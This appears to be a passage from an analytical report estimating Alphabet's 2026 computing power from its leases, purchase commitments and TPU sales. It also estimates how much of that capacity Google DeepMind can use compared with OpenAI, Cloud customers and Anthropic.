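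An analyst on the July call referred to a computing deal with SpaceX, the rocket company in which Alphabet held about $94 billion of shares at the end of June. Alphabet's filing for that quarter lists a short-term lease, signed in June and starting in the third quarter, with a non-cancelable commitment of about $5.8 billion. The filing doesn't name the supplier. At one reported price for the SpaceX contract, $920 million a month, $5.8 billion would cover a little over six months. The timing and amount are consistent with the lease being the SpaceX contract, but they don't prove it.

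The lease is large compared with Alphabet's past rent. Alphabet paid $1.8 billion on its operating leases (ordinary rentals) in the first half of 2026.

The rent equals only about 3% of 2026 capex, but it probably gives Google more computing power than buying machines with the same money would, because Google pays for months of each machine's life rather than all of it. Suppose the owner recovers the cost of its machines over five years, and half the rent covers power, buildings and profit. The machines then cost about $15 billion if the $5.8 billion rent covers a full year, the longest that accounting rules allow for a short-term lease, or about $28 billion if it covers about six months. The lease would provide between 0.6 and 1.2 million H100e at the $22,500 per H100e that Google seems to pay for Nvidia hardware.

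That would add 5–10% to the 12.7 million H100e that Google may own at the end of 2026. These are guesses about a contract whose terms are mostly unknown, but they suggest rented capacity has become too large to ignore. Google could also lose this capacity quickly when the lease ends.

#### Leases and commitments for later years

Alphabet has also signed longer leases, mainly for data centers. Payments on leases that had not yet begun came to $85.2 billion in June 2026 and $130.5 billion in September, Rijo reports. The leases in the June total start between 2026 and 2031 and run for one to 26 years. Leases that haven't begun add no computing power yet. Once they start, Google can put its own servers in buildings it didn't pay to construct, so each dollar of capex should buy more computing power.

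These leases are part of the $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's third-quarter filing. Most of the rest, $924.4 billion, is purchase commitments, up from $707.0 billion in June. According to the June filing, these are mainly long-term agreements that secure production capacity for technical infrastructure and for parts of products that Alphabet sells. They also include energy contracts running as late as 2054 and licenses for content such as video. The leases and purchase commitments total $1.055 trillion, and the remaining $25 billion or so is probably payments on leases that have already begun, which came to $24.3 billion in June.

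The $1.08 trillion should not be added to Alphabet's capex forecasts, because much of it will become capex when suppliers deliver the equipment, and some will pay for electricity, video rights or chips for customers. Alphabet expects to complete most of the supply agreements by the end of 2030. Spread evenly until then, the purchase commitments come to a little over $200 billion a year, about the same as Alphabet's expected capex for 2026.

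Alphabet has also guaranteed payments for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Its maximum exposure rose from about $51 billion in June to $98.5 billion in September. These guarantees give Google no computing power unless a tenant defaults on a guaranteed data center lease. Alphabet can then take over the lease and use the building itself.

### Chips that Google sells

Alphabet's capex excludes TPUs that Google intends to sell. Alphabet records them as inventory, as it does Pixel phones, and the cash it spends on them reduces operating cash flow. When a customer takes control of the TPUs, Alphabet removes them from inventory and records their cost against the revenue from the sale.

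TPU systems probably account for most of the $10.9 billion rise in inventory during the first nine months of 2026. Ashkenazi said in July that Alphabet builds up stock before delivering these systems. Alphabet expects to record the large majority of the revenue from its existing TPU sales agreements in 2027, so much of the hardware it held in September will probably end up in customers' data centers.

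These sales can inflate estimates of Google's computing power that start from the number of TPUs produced, but they do not make capex overstate it. If half of the increase in inventory was finished v7 chips, valued at Epoch AI's median price of $12,000 each, Google was holding about 450,000 of them for sale, or 1.1 million H100e. Counting all of the roughly 3 million H100e that Broadcom shipped in the second and third quarters as Google's could then overstate what Google kept by half or more, even before subtracting Anthropic's share.

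The number could be well below 450,000, because inventory also includes phones, unassembled parts and the rest of each TPU system. Selling TPUs may also add slightly to Google's own computing power. Pichai said in April that the sales give the company more economies of scale, which could lower what it pays for the chips it keeps.

### Direction and size of the errors

On these figures, a change in chip mix or a longer deployment lag could distort the 2026 growth rate far more than Intersect or a small change in the share spent on buildings. The sizes below are illustrations based on the calculations above, except for Alphabet's own figures in the table.

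| Source of error | Effect on an estimate based on capex | Approximate size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings, networks and energy | Overstates growth if their share rises | 6% if servers slip from 62% to 58% of infrastructure spending |
| Component prices | Overstates growth if they rise | 9% for a 10% rise in server prices |
| Chip mix | Understates growth if Google shifts toward TPUs, overstates it if toward Nvidia | 24% more computing power added in 2025 for a $5bn shift to TPUs |
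| Memory and software | Understates growth in useful work | Unit cost of running Gemini fell 78% in 2025 |
| Deployment lag | Overstates computing power in use, and its growth if the lag lengthens | Growth of 2.1× instead of 2.6× if the lag goes from three months to six |
| Unpaid bills | Understates equipment acquired | 14% of capex in the year to June 2026 |
| Rented capacity | Understates computing power available | 5–10% at the end of 2026 |
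| TPUs for sale | None, but a count of TPUs produced overstates what Google keeps | Up to about 1 million H100e in September 2026 |

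## How much of Google's computing power its own AI lab can use

Google DeepMind, the lab that builds the Gemini models, can use only part of Google's computing power. At the end of 2025, Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, with perhaps 4 million of them running, and DeepMind could use about 1.6 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

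DeepMind needs chips to run experiments, train new models and answer people's requests with finished ones. Search, YouTube and the advertising business need chips too, mostly for recommender systems, the models that choose which videos or ads each person sees. Google Cloud rents chips to other companies. Its customers include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), which build models that compete with Gemini.

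DeepMind's work is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. Google now uses Gemini to write many of the answers in Search and to match ads to searches. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that its estimates are meant to include frontier AI and basic research but exclude "core business" uses such as ad recommendation. Epoch AI admits that this distinction is not always clear.

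### The half that goes to Google Cloud

On Alphabet's February call, Ashkenazi said that "just over half" of Alphabet's machine-learning compute would go to Cloud in 2026. Epoch AI notes that Alphabet expected to give Cloud around half of its computing capacity in 2025.

Some of that half still runs Gemini. Cloud sells businesses access to the models, either through an interface for their own software (an API) or through subscriptions such as Gemini Enterprise, and the chips that serve these businesses count toward Cloud's share. Google's models processed about 10 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a minute through its API in early 2026. *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！* (王, 2026) reported almost 32 billion a minute by October. Computing power for serving has probably grown more slowly, because Google keeps cutting the cost of each response.

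Ashkenazi did not say how Alphabet measures Cloud's half, which could matter a great deal. Google's Nvidia chips cost far more per H100e than its TPUs, and it buys them largely for Cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia hardware accounted for about 58% of Google's spending on AI chips in 2025 but only 23% of the computing power it added. If Alphabet measures by cost, Cloud could receive just over half of the money but much less than half of the H100e. This is an extreme case, because many Cloud customers, including Anthropic, rent TPUs.

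### Epoch AI's comparison with OpenAI in May

In May 2026 Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's total. It gave half of the total to Cloud and divided the other half between DeepMind and internal uses such as recommender systems. It then counted Gemini use by Cloud customers as part of DeepMind's computing power:

DeepMind's share = 50% − other internal uses + Gemini use within Cloud

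DeepMind's share is therefore above half only if Gemini uses more computing power through Cloud than recommender systems and other internal services use elsewhere in Google. Epoch AI thought the internal services probably used more. If they used 15% of Google's total and Gemini used 10% through Cloud, DeepMind would have 45%. These two percentages are illustrative, since Google publishes neither.

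If DeepMind could use 45% of the 4 million H100e that were probably running at the end of 2025, it would have had 1.8 million, compared with about 1.7 million for OpenAI. A slightly lower share or total would put OpenAI ahead, and Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear which lab had more. Google as a whole had more than twice as much computing power as OpenAI.

The OpenAI figure is more reliable because OpenAI disclosed that the data centers it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to H100e using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI also made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing and got almost the same result, 1.64 million H100e compared with 1.74 million.

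The comparison slightly favors DeepMind because it includes the chips that serve Gemini to Google Cloud customers but probably leaves out the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers. Epoch AI thinks including Microsoft's chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, to almost 2.2 million.

### The September estimate

Epoch AI published a fuller set of estimates in September 2026 in its AI Chip Users explorer. It covers the computing power each lab uses, whether or not the lab or its parent company owns the chips, and excludes capacity the parent rents to others. As with its chip counts, Epoch AI (2026) reports a median and a 90% range from many randomized runs, though some of the inputs are partly guesswork.

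| Lab | Median at end of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The median estimate is that DeepMind can use about 40% of Google's installed computing power, somewhat less than "slightly under half". The estimates range from about 25% to 64%. Epoch AI attributes this wide range to uncertainty about how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, Cloud customers and other uses.

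The new estimate changes the May comparison only slightly. OpenAI's median estimate is now a little higher than DeepMind's, but the ranges overlap heavily. If the two estimates are treated as independent, there is roughly a 40% chance that DeepMind had more computing power.

OpenAI has probably pulled ahead since then. In May Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold again in 2026, to roughly 7 million H100e. Google's installed computing power would reach about 10.1 million H100e by the end of 2026 if price-performance stays flat and chips take three months to install. DeepMind would need 69% of that to match OpenAI. If its share stays at 40%, it would have about 4 million H100e. OpenAI could fall short of that projection, because the fourfold figure depends on forecasts of its data center capacity at the end of the year.

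### How Alphabet divides scarce capacity

Alphabet has been short of computing power throughout 2026. On Alphabet's April call, Pichai said that when he allocates capacity, he starts with what DeepMind needs to develop and train frontier models, because the rest of the company builds on them. Alphabet then makes long-range plans for core areas such as Search and YouTube, and for Cloud. He added that Cloud revenue would have been higher that quarter if Google had been able to meet demand.

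Ashkenazi said in February that Alphabet estimates what each proposed investment could return in the near and long term, for its own products and for outside customers, and that it uses those estimates first to set total spending and then to divide it.

Pichai's rule protects model development, but Google still has to decide how much DeepMind "needs". The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, which retells a Bloomberg report, describes Google researchers, some of them at DeepMind, competing for chips that the company also sells to Anthropic and Meta. Google did not dispute this on the record and said that shortages affect the whole industry. The report is compatible with Pichai's account, because a company can reserve enough chips for its next large training run and still leave researchers waiting to test new ideas, which also takes a lot of chips.

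Serving models to users could also limit the computing power available for research. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving and half to research and development, including training. Google publishes no such figure for DeepMind. If most of DeepMind's additional chips go to serving Gemini, its total computing power can grow quickly while its researchers get little of the increase.

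### Capacity promised to customers

Google Cloud's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, gives some idea of how much future capacity Google has already committed. The backlog rose from $240 billion at the end of 2025 to $462 billion in March 2026. Pichai (2026) put it at $514 billion for June in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and 王 reports $561 billion for September, with more than half due to become revenue within 24 months.

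That means at least $280 billion over two years, or $140 billion a year. Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $30.7 billion, or $123 billion a year at that rate. Existing contracts alone would therefore keep Cloud somewhat busier over the next two years than it is now. New customers would add to that, as would existing customers who buy more than they committed to. By July, customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%.

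Most of the recent increase in Cloud's backlog of customer commitments came in a single quarter. The backlog equaled 3.4 years of Cloud revenue at the end of 2025, 5.8 years in March 2026 and 4.6 years in September, based on each quarter's revenue. It grew much faster than revenue early in the year and has grown more slowly than revenue since.

These dollars can't be reliably converted into H100e, because the backlog also covers security software, data storage and Gemini subscriptions, which use very different amounts of computing power per dollar. It also includes sales of TPU hardware, which take no capacity from Google's own data centers. Ashkenazi said in April, however, that most of the backlog came from ordinary cloud contracts. Rijo reports that Alphabet's total revenue backlog of $567.7 billion includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI. Google is a minority partner in this joint venture,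 which will offer TPU systems to its own customers.

#### Anthropic's share

Anthropic is probably the clearest case of a rival using Google's chips. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that at the end of 2025, about 650,000 H100e of Anthropic's computing power came from Nvidia chips and TPUs rather than Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic rented these chips from both Amazon and Google, so the ones it rented from Google made up at most about a sixth of Google's installed computing power.

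That share could become much larger. According to The Next Web, Google has agreed to supply Anthropic with five gigawatts of TPU capacity over five years. At the average efficiency that Epoch AI estimates for Google's recent TPUs, five gigawatts is about 5 million H100e, as much as Google owned at the end of 2025. Newer chips should provide more computing power from the same electricity. Google will also have much more computing power by the time it has delivered all five gigawatts, so the deal doesn't mean that Anthropic will take most of its chips.

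### Whether customers leave the lab with less

Selling computing power to customers almost certainly reduces how much DeepMind can use in the short run. Google can't add chips and data centers quickly, so DeepMind can't use capacity this year that Google has promised to a customer. Over several years, the effect depends on how much larger Google's fleet becomes because of those customers. If they reduce DeepMind's share from 40% to 30%, the fleet has to be a third larger than it would otherwise have been for DeepMind to have the same amount of computing power.

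Cloud customers seem to help pay for a larger fleet. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's operating income was $11.1 billion in the third quarter, more than three times its level a year earlier. Google Cloud also has more than 100 significant TPU customers, whose orders spread the cost of designing each chip over more units.

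But Cloud customers' payments don't yet cover their part of the expansion. If Cloud accounts for half of Alphabet's capex, its part of the third-quarter total was about $26 billion. Cloud's operating income plus all of Alphabet's depreciation on property and equipment, a non-cash cost, comes to $19.5 billion. Alphabet has to cover the difference with borrowing, new shares and money from its other businesses until Cloud earns it back from the new machines. The $84.8 billion equity raise that Gerut describes was partly a way to fund capacity that customers are expected to pay for later.

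Some of the money that customers pay Google also comes from Google. The Next Web reports that Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic in the same deal that provides the five gigawatts. Anthropic's contract is therefore weaker evidence of independent demand than one with a bank or a carmaker would be, though Anthropic may well earn enough from its own customers to pay its bills.

DeepMind would probably have more computing power than before even with a much smaller share of Google's total. If it could use 30% of the 10.1 million H100e that Google may have running at the end of 2026, it would have about 3 million, nearly twice its estimated total a year earlier.
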